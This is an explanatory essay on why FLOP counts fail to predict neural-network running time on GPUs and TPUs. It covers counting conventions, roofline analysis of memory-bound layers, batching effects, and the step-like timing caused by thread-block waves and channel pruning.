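# Why FLOP counts do not predict running time on GPUs and TPUs, and whether a corrected count can

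## What does a FLOP count measure, and why was it taken as a measure of cost?

A computer runs a neural network as a very long series of additions and multiplications, and the network's FLOP count is the number of them. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in floating-point format, which computers use for fractions and very large or very small values. The count is convenient because anyone who knows a network's design can work it out by hand, without running the network. Machine-learning researchers have long used it as a measure of a network's cost, and lawmakers now use it in thresholds that decide which AI models fall under certain rules.

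But the FLOP count is a poor guide to how long a network takes to run. In *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations*, Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla (2021) timed layers on a GPU. The layers had identical FLOP counts, but the slowest took about fourteen times as long as the fastest. Asperti et al. proposed a corrected count, α-FLOPs, which multiplies the ordinary count by a fitted factor that shrinks as the layer's input gets wider and taller.

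A FLOP count measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures speed. Manufacturers quote a peak FLOP/s for each chip, the rate it would reach with all its arithmetic units constantly busy. Google's *How to Think About TPUs* lists a peak of 459 trillion FLOP/s for the TPU v5p, a Google chip for neural networks. A program's utilisation is the speed it achieves as a share of that peak. Monitoring tools use "GPU utilisation" differently, for the share of time in which the chip is doing anything at all. Many authors write FLOPS for both the amount and the speed, so the reader has to work out which one they mean.

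Running time, or wall-clock time, is the time that passes while a given machine does the computation. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, distinguish it from latency and throughput. Latency is the time taken by one forward pass, in which the data goes through the network once. Throughput is the number of examples the machine finishes per second. If a chip processes 100 images together in one second, its throughput is 100 images per second, but its latency is one second, so a person who needs only one of those results still waits the full second.

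### One operation or two

Published FLOP counts for the same network can differ by a factor of two, depending on how they count the step that neural networks repeat most often, which is to multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. For example, the inner product of two lists of n numbers multiplies them pair by pair and sums the results, which takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, or 2n − 1 FLOP. But modern processors have an instruction, the fused multiply-add, that does a multiplication and an addition together, faster than two separate instructions would. The count for the inner product is therefore n if one counts instructions and about 2n if one counts arithmetic operations.

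Asperti and colleagues count multiplications and additions separately. So does the counter in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, which counts 2·m·n·k operations for multiplying an m×k matrix by a k×n matrix. Facebook's *Source code for fvcore.nn.flop_count* counts a fused multiply-add, which combines a multiplication and an addition, as one operation, though its developers note that "Flop is not a well-defined concept". AIcrowd's newer counter also counts it as one because, according to its manual, *flop counting model*, the hardware executes the pair as a single instruction. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of running time and energy on small Nvidia computers, uses counts from a larger Nvidia chip, which reports fused multiply-adds, lone multiplications and lone additions separately. It doubles the number of fused multiply-adds before adding the three counts together.

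In *Questions about TorchVision MobileNet V2 GFLOPS in Pytorch website*, a post on the PyTorch forum, a user asked why the site listed 0.3 "GFLOPS" (billions) for MobileNet V2, a small image network whose designers had reported 300 million multiply-adds. The user expected 0.6, counting each multiply-add as two operations. The site's figure matches the number of multiply-adds, and its label is also confusing because "GFLOPS" usually means billions of operations per second, which is a speed.

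*Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats the matter as an open dispute, along with whether to count activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers. In software, the answers depend on which operations the programmers happened to cover. According to its documentation, PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* counts an operation as zero if it has no formula for it, unless the operation breaks down into others that do have one.

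The factor of two cancels within one table of results. It matters when someone compares figures from different papers, or divides a count by a chip's peak FLOP/s, because Google, for example, counts a multiply-add as two operations in such calculations. The formulas below also count it as two.

### Dense and convolutional layers

A network consists of layers, each of which turns one block of numbers into another. In a dense layer every output depends on every input. The layer has a table of weights, numbers that training has adjusted, with one weight for each pair of input and output. To get one output, the computer multiplies each input by its weight, sums the products and adds one more constant, the bias. With D_in inputs that makes D_in multiplications, D_in − 1 additions for the sum and one addition for the bias, or 2·D_in operations in all. There are D_out outputs, so the layer needs

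2·D_in·D_out

A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 10, as the last step of an image classifier with ten categories might, needs 2 × 1,000 × 10 = 20,000 FLOPs.

Convolutional layers are the workhorse of image networks. The input is a grid of positions, W wide and H high, with C_in numbers at each position. In a colour photograph C_in is 3, for red, green and blue; deeper in a network there may be hundreds of these "channels", and they no longer stand for colours. The layer slides a small square window, the kernel, K positions on a side, across the grid. At each stop the computer multiplies the K²·C_in numbers under the window by as many weights and sums the products, which takes about 2·K²·C_in operations and yields a single number. It repeats this with C_out different sets of weights, so that each position ends up with C_out output channels. And it does all of that at every one of the W·H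 positions, which gives

2·K²·C_in·C_out·W·H

The formula assumes that the kernel moves one position at a time and that zeros pad the edges, so the output grid is as large as the input. If the kernel takes bigger steps, W and H must be the dimensions of the smaller output. Asperti and colleagues write S for the number of positions, W·H.

A convolution with a 3×3 kernel on a 10×10 grid, with 3 channels in and 10 out, has a count of 2 × 9 × 3 × 10 × 100 = 54,000. Leaving biases aside, this layer has only 270 weights, against 10,000 in the dense layer above, but it needs 2.7 times the arithmetic because it uses each weight 100 times, once per position. With a 1×1 kernel, the count falls to 6,000. Facebook's programmers use that 1×1 layer and the 1,000-to-10 dense layer as their worked example, and their counter returns 3,000 and 10,000, half of the 6,000 and 20,000 counted here.

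A dense layer is a convolution whose kernel and grid are both 1×1, so setting K = W = H = 1 in the second formula gives the first, with channels in place of inputs and outputs. Both operations are matrix multiplications, and so is most of attention, the central operation in language models, which PyTorch counts as two matrix products. The usual counts leave out small terms. For example, the standard library routine for matrix multiplication also rescales the result and adds it to an existing matrix, and Asperti and colleagues put the full count at m·n·(2k + 3). For k = 1,000, the usual 2·m·n·k is 0.15 percent too low.

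Training a model takes more arithmetic per example than using it, because each forward pass is followed by a backward pass that works out how to change each weight. PyTorch counts the backward pass of a convolution as two more convolutions, one for the layer's inputs and one for its weights, each with the same count as the forward one. A training step therefore takes roughly three times as many FLOP as a forward pass. The total FLOP over all training steps is called the training compute, and AI laws set thresholds on it.

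### What the chips do with the work

A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many small arithmetic units, called cores, that work at the same time. Asperti and colleagues used a laptop GPU, the Nvidia Quadro T2000, with 1,024 cores. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) repeated the experiments in *FLOPs vs Real Work* on an Nvidia RTX 4090, which has 16,384. The cores sit in larger groups, and Google's *How to Think About GPUs* describes Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, as 132 units that specialise in matrix multiplication, joined to a stack of fast memory. A tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's own design, concentrates its arithmetic in a few large grids of multiply-add circuits, typically 128 by 128, that the matrices pass through.

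All of these circuits work on numbers that must first be brought from memory. Both kinds of chip have a small, very fast memory close to the arithmetic circuits and a much larger, slower main memory. According to Modular's *gpu architecture fundamentals*, the H100 has 50 megabytes of shared on-chip cache and 80 gigabytes of main memory. The main memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, a rate called the memory bandwidth. A TPU's on-chip memory has about 22 times the bandwidth of its main memory but holds very little data.

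This is why programmers send work in batches. In an example from Google, a dense layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs runs on a TPU v5e, with weights of one byte each. Fetching the 67 megabytes of weights from main memory takes about 83 microseconds, while the arithmetic for one input takes about a third of a microsecond. If the chip processes only one input, its arithmetic units are idle for nearly the whole time. Because all inputs use the same weights, the chip can process about 270 of them together before the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. The number of inputs processed together is the batch size.

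Operational intensity is the number of operations done per byte moved from memory. It is about 2 in the example with a batch of one, and Google's *All About Rooflines* gives one half for the inner product of two long lists. Machine balance is the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth, here about 490 operations per byte. A computation whose operational intensity is below the machine balance is limited by memory bandwidth. The roofline model, as presented in ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), the slides of a supercomputing course, estimates the best achievable FLOP/s as the smaller of the peak and the bandwidth times the operational intensity. For the batch of one, that is 2 × 810 billion, or about 1.6 trillion FLOP/s, 0.4 percent of the peak. This is a best case, since the model assumes that the chip can move data and calculate at the same time without either slowing the other.

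### Time as the count times a constant

To use a FLOP count as a stand-in for time, one has to suppose that

running time = t_FLOP × FLOP count,

where t_FLOP is a fixed time per operation on the machine in question. Barba Roque and Cruz write the assumption out in this form and call it naive, because the times of operations that run in parallel do not add up.

A FLOP count was a reasonable measure of running time for programs that execute one operation at a time. Asperti and colleagues explain that a floating-point operation takes several clock cycles, longer than most other instructions except reads and writes to main memory, so arithmetic tends to take up most of a numerical program's running time. FLOP counts can also be used to compare networks without knowing t_FLOP, the time per operation. If t_FLOP is the same for every layer, a network with half the FLOPs takes half the time on any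 given machine, so the counts alone rank networks by speed. The ranking can be wrong if t_FLOP varies between layers.

Some measurements supported using the operation count to estimate running time. In *An Analysis of Deep Neural Network Models for Practical Applications*, Canziani, Culurciello and Paszke (2016) timed 14 image networks on an Nvidia Jetson TX1, a small embedded computer with a 256-core GPU. For batches of 16, the time per image increased roughly in a straight line with the operation count. They concluded that the count is "a reliable estimate of the inference time", which is the time a trained network takes to run.

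Their own data show, though, that the time per operation was not fixed even on that one chip. The slope of the line changed between batches of 1 and batches of 16, and AlexNet, the oldest of the networks, ran about three times faster per image in batches of 64 than one image at a time. The networks also differed enormously in size, which made a good fit easier to get. A line through points that far apart can look good and still miss badly on two networks with similar counts. *Hidden costs for inference with deep network on embedded system devices* (2026) measured ten networks on embedded devices and found no correlation between operation count and inference time.

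### The Green AI argument

*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), a position paper from the Allen Institute for AI, made the best-known case for the FLOP count as a standard measure of cost. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, which increased their carbon footprint and made them too expensive for students and most universities. Researchers gave efficiency little attention. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, 75 to 90 percent, depending on the conference, aimed at accuracy. *Green AI* used the term Red AI for the practice of using more computing power to improve accuracy, and called for researchers to report efficiency alongside accuracy.

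For that they needed a number that stays the same across laboratories, years and machines, so that models could be compared fairly. Carbon emissions depend on the local electricity supply. Electricity use and running time both depend on the hardware. Running time also varies with the number of cores and the other jobs on the machine, and a shorter time may reflect a better chip rather than a better model. The number of parameters (the weights and biases) does not depend on hardware, but models with similar numbers of parameters can do very different amounts of work, as the 270-weight convolution and the dense layer above show. The paper's example is AlexNet, which has more parameters than the later ResNet but needs far fewer operations.

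"Green AI" settled on the operation count because it can be calculated from a model's design alone and is the same on any hardware. The paper also argued that the count is tied to the energy a model consumes and is "strongly correlated with the running time", citing Canziani and colleagues for the latter. It called the count FPO because the term FLOP had no single definition. It conceded that the count leaves out memory use and that two implementations of one model can do very different amounts of work.

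The recommendation matched what many people were already doing. Two years later, Dehghani and colleagues called the FLOP count the most common cost indicator in recent computer-vision papers. *Green AI* (2025), a systematic review of the field that shares the earlier paper's title, still treats the definition by Schwartz and colleagues as the reference point for later ones. AIcrowd's manual gives the same reason for preferring counts to wall-clock time: the same code always produces the same number.

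Two of the arguments for the count conflict. Schwartz and colleagues rejected running time because it changes with the hardware, but recommended the FLOP count partly because it correlates with running time. A count that is the same on every machine can track running time on all of them only if a faster chip speeds up every network by the same factor. If one chip is better suited to wide layers and another to large batches, no hardware-independent number can rank networks by speed on both. The group seems to have become less sure of the correlation. In the version they published in 2020, they changed "strongly correlated" to "often correlated" and added that communication between a machine's components uses energy that the count does not capture.

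## Why can layers with equal FLOP counts differ fourteenfold in running time?

Asperti and colleagues measured the fourteenfold gap on a laptop GPU, a Quadro T2000. They took a dense layer with 12,800 inputs and 12,800 outputs, about the largest the GPU could handle, and built several convolutional layers with the same count of 327.68 million FLOP. All the convolutions had 1×1 kernels. They varied S, the number of positions, and reduced the number of channels as S grew to keep the FLOP count constant. They ran each layer 2,000 times and averaged the running times.

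The dense layer took 6.40 milliseconds. A convolution over a single position performs the same calculation and took 6.39. The time fell to 3.22 milliseconds with two positions, 1.63 with four and 0.45 with sixteen. The paper describes the sixteen-position layer as "approximately 16 times faster" than the dense one, but the times in its table give a ratio of 14. The slowest layer took about 19.5 picoseconds per operation and the fastest 1.4.

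### Larger kernels

The group also timed convolutions with kernels from 1×1 to 30×30 in two experiments that kept the FLOP count fixed. The first kept the grid at 10×10 and reduced the number of channels as the kernel grew. The second kept the number of channels fixed and reduced the grid from 300×300 to 10×10. If the FLOP count determined running time, time would not change with kernel size in either experiment.

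Each experiment covered four layer sizes, which the paper labels 225, 490, 900 and 2,025 million FLOP. Barba Roque and Cruz, who took the settings from the 2021 dataset, list 150 channels for the largest layers in the shrinking-grid experiment. By the paper's formula, such a layer needs 4,050 million FLOP, twice the label. So the paper seems to count a multiply-add as one operation in the labels and as two elsewhere.

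When the channels shrank, the running time stayed roughly constant, except that 1×1 kernels ran much faster than larger ones. When the grid shrank, the running time rose with the kernel size, possibly with its square.

Both experiments include the same layer at the largest kernel size, with a 30×30 kernel, a 10×10 grid and 150 channels. Comparing the other layers with this one shows that large kernels are not unusually slow, since a 30×30 kernel takes about as long as a 5×5 one when the grid is fixed. Asperti and colleagues conclude that the FLOP formula instead overestimates the running time of layers with large grids and small kernels, presumably because a GPU can spread a convolution over its cores more easily along the grid than along the kernel. They also ran both experiments on a single CPU core. They attribute the mismatch to massively parallel hardware and base their α-FLOPs formula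 on this explanation.

The four 1×1 layers don't obviously differ, though, in how well their work divides among cores. The dense layer has 12,800 outputs, which the GPU can compute independently of one another. That is plenty of parallel work for 1,024 cores, yet the dense layer was the slowest of all, so its cores must have been waiting for something.

### The roofline model

The slower layers may have been waiting for data. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008) proposed the roofline model as a simple way to check for this. They were writing about multicore CPUs, and they expected the connection to main memory to be the scarce resource on such machines for years to come.

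The roofline model is a graph with operational intensity on the horizontal axis and the speed a program can reach, in FLOP/s, on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. A level line marks the chip's peak FLOP/s. A sloping line marks the memory bandwidth times the operational intensity, since the FLOP/s of a program that does two operations per byte can't exceed twice the number of bytes arriving per second. Together the lines form a roof that no program can get above. Programs under the sloping part are memory-bound, and those under the flat part are compute-bound.

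The lines meet at what Williams and colleagues call the ridge point, the lowest operational intensity at which a program can reach peak speed. Its value equals the machine balance, but they avoided that older term because other authors had used it for traffic between the processor and its cache, and they wanted to count only the bytes that pass between the cache and main memory. The distinction matters for neural networks because weights that stay in the cache cause no main-memory traffic, while weights that don't fit must be read from main memory again on every run.

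The Roofline paper compares two AMD processors that fit the same socket and so have the same memory bandwidth. The Opteron X4 has slightly more than four times the peak FLOP/s of the older X2, which raises the ridge point from 1 operation per byte to 4.4. A program with an operational intensity of 1 therefore runs no faster on the X4, despite its higher peak.

ATPESC puts the same model in terms of time:

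running time = the larger of (FLOP ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

Calculating and fetching may not overlap completely, so Google uses the larger of the two times as a lower bound on running time and their sum as an upper bound. The sum is at most twice the larger time, so the crude model is off by at most a factor of two if the chip reaches its rated speeds. Chips often fall slightly short of those speeds. According to Google, Nvidia's H100 usually achieves 80 to 85 percent of its peak FLOP/s, and TPUs get closer to 95 percent.

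A program can also run far below the roof. Williams and colleagues added lower "ceilings" to mark common causes, such as code that doesn't use the processor's instructions for handling several numbers at once. The model is still in use, and OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* draws the chart automatically for programs on TPUs and GPUs.

### Reading the weights of the four layers

The following calculation, which is not from the 2021 paper, applies the roofline model to the paper's four convolutions, using the card's published specifications. It assumes that each weight is a 32-bit (four-byte) number and that the GPU reads every weight from main memory once per run. The number format and software library are not given in the paper, but 32 bits is the usual default. The GPU can't keep the weights on the chip between runs, because the T2000 has only 1 megabyte of cache and the smallest of the four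 layers has 41 megabytes of weights.

NVIDIA's *Quadro Mobile Line Card* (2019) lists the T2000 with a memory bandwidth of 128 gigabytes per second and a peak of 3.5 trillion FLOP/s. Smith's *NVIDIA Releases Quadro RTX, Quadro T, and Quadro P620/P520 GPUs for Notebooks* (2019) lists the same peak, and its memory figures, 8 gigabits per second on each of 128 lines, give the same bandwidth.

At peak speed, the arithmetic in each layer takes 327.68 million ÷ 3.5 trillion seconds, or about 0.09 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes much longer, by an amount that varies from layer to layer.

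| Positions (S) | Channels in, out | Weights | Time to read the weights | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,800, 12,800 | 655 MB | 5.12 ms | 6.39 ms |
| 2 | 6,400, 12,800 | 328 MB | 2.56 ms | 3.22 ms |
| 4 | 6,400, 6,400 | 164 MB | 1.28 ms | 1.63 ms |
| 16 | 3,200, 3,200 | 41 MB | 0.32 ms | 0.45 ms |

The measured times increase with the number of bytes moved, but all are longer than the estimates, by about a quarter for the three layers with the most weights and by 40 percent for the one with the fewest. Part of the reason is surely that memory seldom delivers its rated bandwidth. In tests by Williams and colleagues, the Opteron X4 sustained 16.6 gigabytes per second, just under 80 percent of its nominal 21.2, and the T2000 reached about the same share here.

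The fit improves further if each run is assumed to include a small fixed time. A straight line through the times for one and two positions has a fixed part of 0.056 milliseconds and a slope equivalent to reading 103 gigabytes per second. This line gives 1.64 and 0.45 milliseconds for the other two layers, and the group measured 1.63 and 0.45. The fixed part might be the time needed to start a calculation on the GPU. Four points are few, and a line through two of them is a modest test, but such close agreement would be unlikely if the time depended mainly on something other than the weights.

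A 1×1 convolution does two operations per weight at each of its S positions and reads four bytes per weight, so its operational intensity in the roofline model is S/2. The four layers therefore have intensities of 0.5, 1, 2 and 8 operations per byte. All four are memory-bound, because the T2000's machine balance is about 27 operations per byte. The single-position layer achieved 51 billion FLOP/s, 1.5 percent of the card's peak, and the sixteen-position layer achieved 722 billion, or 21 percent.

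The fourteenfold gap depends on which layers are compared. A layer with 64 positions and 1,600 channels would have the same FLOP count, and its weights would take up only 10 megabytes. Its estimated running time is 0.09 milliseconds, this time limited by the arithmetic, which would make it more than fifty times faster than the dense layer. Some fixed overhead would narrow that gap in practice. Beyond about 55 positions, arithmetic takes longer on the T2000 than reading the weights, so adding positions at a constant FLOP count no longer reduces the running time.

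Parallelism still plays an indirect part. On a processor with the same memory that could do only one billion operations per second, the arithmetic for any of the four layers would take 328 milliseconds and the reading no more than about 5. All four would take practically the same time, and the FLOP count would predict it well. Adding cores shortens the arithmetic but not the reading, so on a chip with enough cores most of the time goes to reading, which the FLOP count leaves out.

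### Why more positions, or a larger batch, cost so little

In a 1×1 convolution, the GPU multiplies an input matrix, with a row for each position and a column for each input channel, by a weight matrix. With sixteen rows, it does sixteen times as much arithmetic per weight fetched as it would with one.

*Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022), a survey of ways to speed up training, gives the general rule that the way to raise a matrix multiplication's operations per byte is to enlarge its smallest dimension. Multiplying a 4096×64 matrix by a 64×8192 matrix uses each number in the left matrix 8,192 times and each number in the right matrix 4,096 times, but does only 64 multiplications for each number in the result. Doubling the 64 therefore raises the operations per byte more than doubling the 4,096 or the 8,192 would. In the four layers on the T2000, S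 was the smallest dimension, so enlarging it at the expense of the channels, which were in the thousands, was bound to raise the operations per byte.

Google works the rule out for the dense layers of language models. Multiplying B inputs of length D by a D×F table of weights takes 2·B·D·F operations. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, the chip moves 2·B·D bytes of inputs, 2·D·F bytes of weights and 2·B·F bytes of outputs. The operational intensity is therefore

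B·D·F ÷ (B·D + D·F + B·F)

When B is much smaller than D and F, the weights dominate the sum in the denominator, so the operational intensity is close to the batch size, B. A TPU v5e has a machine balance of 240 operations per byte for 16-bit arithmetic, so it needs a batch of about 240 before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. An H100 needs about 298. In a language model, the batch size here is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that pass through the layer together, whether they come from one text or many.

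The approximation assumes that the inputs and outputs are small beside the weights. If D and F are only 1,024, this no longer holds, and the break-even batch on the TPU nearly doubles. Storing the weights in 8 bits while calculating in 16 halves the bytes to fetch and lowers the break-even batch to about 120. Batching helps because the inputs share the weights. If each input had its own weight matrix, the operational intensity would stay at about 2 (with 8-bit numbers) however large the batch, and batching would gain nothing.

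Asperti and colleagues saw that batching helped on the T2000. They guessed that batch size would behave like another spatial dimension, since a dense layer applied to sixteen inputs does the same arithmetic as a 1×1 convolution over sixteen positions. They tested large dense layers with growing batches. The FLOP count is proportional to the batch size, but the running time rose only slowly from the time for a single input. The roofline estimate for the 12,800-by-12,800 layer has the same form: reading the weights takes 5.12 milliseconds regardless of batch size, and the arithmetic takes 0.09 milliseconds per input. Up to about 55 inputs, each extra input adds almost no time.

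### What the bytes do not explain

The roofline estimate fails for larger kernels. In the shrinking-grid experiment with 150 channels, again with 32-bit numbers, the arithmetic comes to 4,050 million FLOP for every kernel size, which takes about 1.16 milliseconds at the T2000's peak. With a 1×1 kernel on a 300×300 grid, the GPU reads 54 megabytes of input and writes 54 megabytes of output, which takes 0.84 milliseconds. With a 30×30 kernel on a 10×10 grid, the inputs and outputs are tiny, but reading the 81 megabytes of weights takes 0.63 milliseconds. Kernel sizes in between move less data. The arithmetic should therefore set the running time, which should be the same for every kernel size, but Asperti and colleagues found that it rose steeply with kernel size.

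The weights may still be involved. In this experiment, both the weights and the measured time grow roughly with the square of the kernel size. From 4×4 kernels onward, the weights no longer fit in the T2000's 1 megabyte of cache. A program that fetched them several times in each run would produce this curve. It would also produce the level line in the shrinking-channel experiment, where the weights total 81 megabytes for every kernel size. But the 2021 paper reports only times, and confirming this explanation would require counting the bytes moved between memory and chip.

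That account would not explain the 1×1 kernels in the shrinking-channel experiment either. Those layers have as many weights as the others and run on the same 10×10 grid, but they were much faster. The most likely cause is the software, because a 1×1 convolution needs only a matrix multiplication, which chip makers have put great effort into tuning, while larger kernels need other algorithms. Barba Roque and Cruz repeated the experiments on a newer card and saw irregular times for larger kernels. They point out that Nvidia's libraries contain several convolution algorithms and can switch between them depending on the input size, and they say cache size is probably a factor too. The roofline model takes the number of bytes moved as an input, so it can't predict which algorithm a library will choose or how much data that algorithm will move.

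### Measurements on data-centre chips

The T2000 is a small laptop card, and its low memory bandwidth might exaggerate the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues measured an A100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020, with more than ten times the T2000's memory bandwidth. They timed individual operations with 16-bit numbers. Each trial had four warm-up runs followed by ten timed runs, and they repeated it five times.

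Running time was proportional to the FLOP count for square matrices of about 4,096 rows or more, but nearly unrelated to it for small matrices. Some calculations took longer than others that did strictly more arithmetic. Bartoldson and colleagues attributed this to the time needed to launch a program on the GPU, memory bandwidth and details of the software.

Running time also differed between kinds of operation with the same FLOP count. Normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network, do very little arithmetic on each number they read, and they took around ten times as long as matrix multiplications. Most of the difference between kinds of operation disappeared when the researchers plotted time against the total size of each operation's inputs and outputs, which is a rough measure of the bytes moved.

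The paper then tests two changes to a whole network, ResNet-50, on batches of 128 images. Replacing each layer's table of weights with the product of two smaller tables cut the FLOP count considerably but made the network slower, because it had more steps to launch and more intermediate results to write and read back. Removing the normalisation layers hardly changed the FLOP count but made the network much faster. The total size of inputs and outputs put the versions of the network in the right order of running time, but it was too imprecise to predict the times themselves, and the paper advises measuring time directly. FLOP counts could also mislead on a server with 64 CPU cores and with two newer image networks, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B.

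A more recent comparison of Nvidia's H100 and H200, in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026), comes close to isolating memory bandwidth. The version of the H100 tested has the same peak speed as the H200, 67 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, but the H200 has twice the memory bandwidth, 4.89 terabytes per second against 2.41. Dividing a FLOP count by the peak speed would predict the same running time on both.

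The H100 and H200 were nearly equal on very large matrix multiplications. The H100 was slightly faster at the same power limit because the H200's faster memory leaves less power for its arithmetic units. A benchmark that does little except read and write memory ran faster on the H200, as long as it had enough power. A vision transformer, an image network built on attention, fell between these two cases, closer to the memory-bound one. It ran faster on the H200 at high power limits and faster on the H100 at low ones, and the two were about level at 400 watts. Which chip was faster for this network therefore depended on the power limit, even though the FLOP count stayed the same, and a model based only on peak speeds and bandwidths would miss this.

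The roofline model predicts a modern chip's performance better when the program is more regular. *TileMaxSim* (2026) studied a regular case, a scoring operation for search engines that compares every word of a query with every word of a document. It compared three independent implementations on an H100 over 28 problem sizes, and in the memory-bound range all three came within 6 percent of peak bandwidth. The predicted number of bytes matched the chip's own counters to within 0.003 percent. At all three document lengths tested, the operation changed from memory-bound to compute-bound at the ridge point the model predicted. Convolutions with large kernels are harder to predict because the byte count can't be calculated without knowing which algorithm the library uses.

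Reuse has its most extreme effect in the dense layers of language models. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) ran four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on an H100 NVL, which has a machine balance of 214. While a model reads a prompt, thousands of tokens pass through each dense layer together, and the chip's arithmetic pipelines were 73 to 97 percent busy in these layers. While it writes an answer, each request contributes only one new token at a time, and the pipelines were only 6.5 to 12.7 percent busy in these layers with one to eight requests processed together.

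Memory bandwidth explains much of the difference, since one to eight tokens give an operational intensity of about one to eight operations per byte. Block size also contributes, because the H100's matrix instruction always works on blocks of 64 rows, and a batch of eight fills only an eighth of a block. Siavashi and colleagues warn that the busy figures therefore overstate the useful arithmetic by a factor of 8 to 64.

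Newer chips have not made the memory limit easier to escape. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the A100 can do 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and read 1.56 terabytes per second, a machine balance of 200 FLOPs per byte. Google's figure for the standard H100 is 298, so a dense layer needs a batch about 50% larger on the H100 than on the A100 before its running time starts to follow its FLOP count. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that bandwidth limits a larger share of text generation on the H100, because its arithmetic speed improved more than its memory speed.

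## Why does running time rise in steps as a layer grows?

As a layer grows, its running time on a real chip often stays level over a range of sizes and then jumps. The chip processes work in blocks of a fixed size, and a nearly empty block takes as long as a full one. The roofline model instead predicts a small rise with each added channel, because each channel adds a little arithmetic and a few bytes.

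Suppose that a chip computes 32 output channels at a time and that each block of 32 takes one millisecond. A layer with 32 channels then takes one millisecond. A layer with 33 channels has only 3 percent more arithmetic but needs a second block, so it takes two milliseconds. A layer with 64 channels fills both blocks and also takes two milliseconds, although its FLOP count is almost twice that of the 33-channel layer. In general,

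running time = time per block × ⌈channels ÷ 32⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number.

Trimming the 64-channel layer to 33 channels removes 48 percent of its arithmetic but saves no time, while trimming one more channel halves the time. The waste matters most in small layers. A layer with 1,025 channels needs 33 blocks where 1,024 channels need 32, so it takes only 3 percent longer.

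### Waves of work on a GPU

Nvidia's Titan V, a GPU for workstations, has 5,120 cores in 80 groups, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Latency-Aware DNN Optimization with GPU Runtime Analysis and Tail Effect Elimination*, traced the steps on this GPU to the way the software hands out a convolution. Each set of weights, which produces one output channel, becomes one block of threads, and each thread computes the output at one position. A group of cores takes on a whole block. If the layer has more blocks than the chip has groups, the chip works through them in successive waves, and the last wave takes as long as the others even if most groups have nothing to do. Hence

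running time = time per wave × ⌈thread blocks ÷ 80⌉

To check the formula, Yu and colleagues timed convolutions with 3×3 kernels on a 64×64 grid with 512 input channels, one image at a time, and varied the number of output channels from 64 to 512. The time jumped once every 80 channels and stayed level in between, so a layer with 81 channels takes as long as one with 160. On one of the middle steps, the GPU ran at 8.5 trillion FLOP/s with the fewest channels and 11.8 trillion with the most, out of a peak of 14.9 trillion. Nvidia's profiler, which records chip activity, counted 73 percent of the groups as busy with the fewest channels and 93 percent with the most. Yu and colleagues don't trust the profiler's figure by itself, because groups with no work sometimes execute useless instructions and the profiler counts them as busy.

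The steps appeared at batch sizes from 1 to 256, for images from 128 to 1,024 pixels on a side, and for 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 kernels. Barba Roque and Cruz also saw steps on the much newer RTX 4090. The exception was the depthwise convolution, in which each kernel reads one input channel instead of all 512. Each wave is then so short that running time rises almost in a straight line.

Waves of thread blocks can't fully explain the steps. Yu and colleagues describe the Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer with a 128-core Nvidia GPU, as having the equivalent of a single group of cores. If one group takes one block at a time, their formula gives a tiny step for every added channel on that chip, which would look like a smooth slope. But *Performance Aware Convolutional Neural Network Channel Pruning for Embedded GPUs* (Radu, Kaszyk and colleagues, 2020) reports a clear staircase on the Nano, much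 like the one on the larger Jetson TX2. For one layer on the TX2, the time dropped at 96 channels and again at 64. These 32-channel steps don't match the number of core groups, and the paper attributes them to the size of the packages in which the device receives its work.

### Why removing channels may save nothing

Channel pruning shrinks a trained network by deleting the channels that contribute least to its answers and retraining what remains. Engineers usually judge the result by its accuracy and FLOP count, but Radu and colleagues looked only at running time. They removed channels from the convolutional layers of three image networks, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, and timed each shortened layer on four embedded devices, taking the median of ten runs. Two devices had Nvidia GPUs and two had Mali GPUs, which Arm designs for phones and similar devices.

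On the Jetson TX2, the layer with steps at 96 and 64 channels took the same time at every width above 96, so pruning it to 97 channels did not make it faster. Pruning it to 96 made it run 1.3 times faster.

Pruning could make a layer slower on the Mali GPU of the HiKey 970, a development board. A ResNet-50 layer run with Arm's own software library took 14 milliseconds with 93 to 96 channels but 23 milliseconds with 92. A simulator running the same program counted the instructions the GPU executes, and the ratios between those counts show that the library handles channels in groups of four, at 35.3 million arithmetic instructions per group.

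| Output channels | Groups of four | Jobs sent to the GPU | Arithmetic instructions for the matrix multiplication | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 23 | 2 (20 groups + 3 groups) | 813 million | 23 ms |
| 93 | 24 | 1 | 848 million | 14 ms |
| 96 | 24 | 1 | 848 million | 14 ms |
| 97 | 25 | 2 (24 groups + 1 group) | 883 million | 23 ms |

With 93 channels the GPU does the work of 96, as in the toy example but with a block of four. The jump at 92 channels has a different cause. The 92-channel layer executes 4 percent fewer instructions than the 93-channel one, but the software splits them into two jobs. Radu and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra communication between processor and GPU and the extra set-up on the GPU. Running time therefore follows two parallel staircases, and a layer can move from the lower to the upper one when it loses a few channels. In a much wider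 layer, 2,036 channels took 19.69 milliseconds and 2,024 took 7.67.

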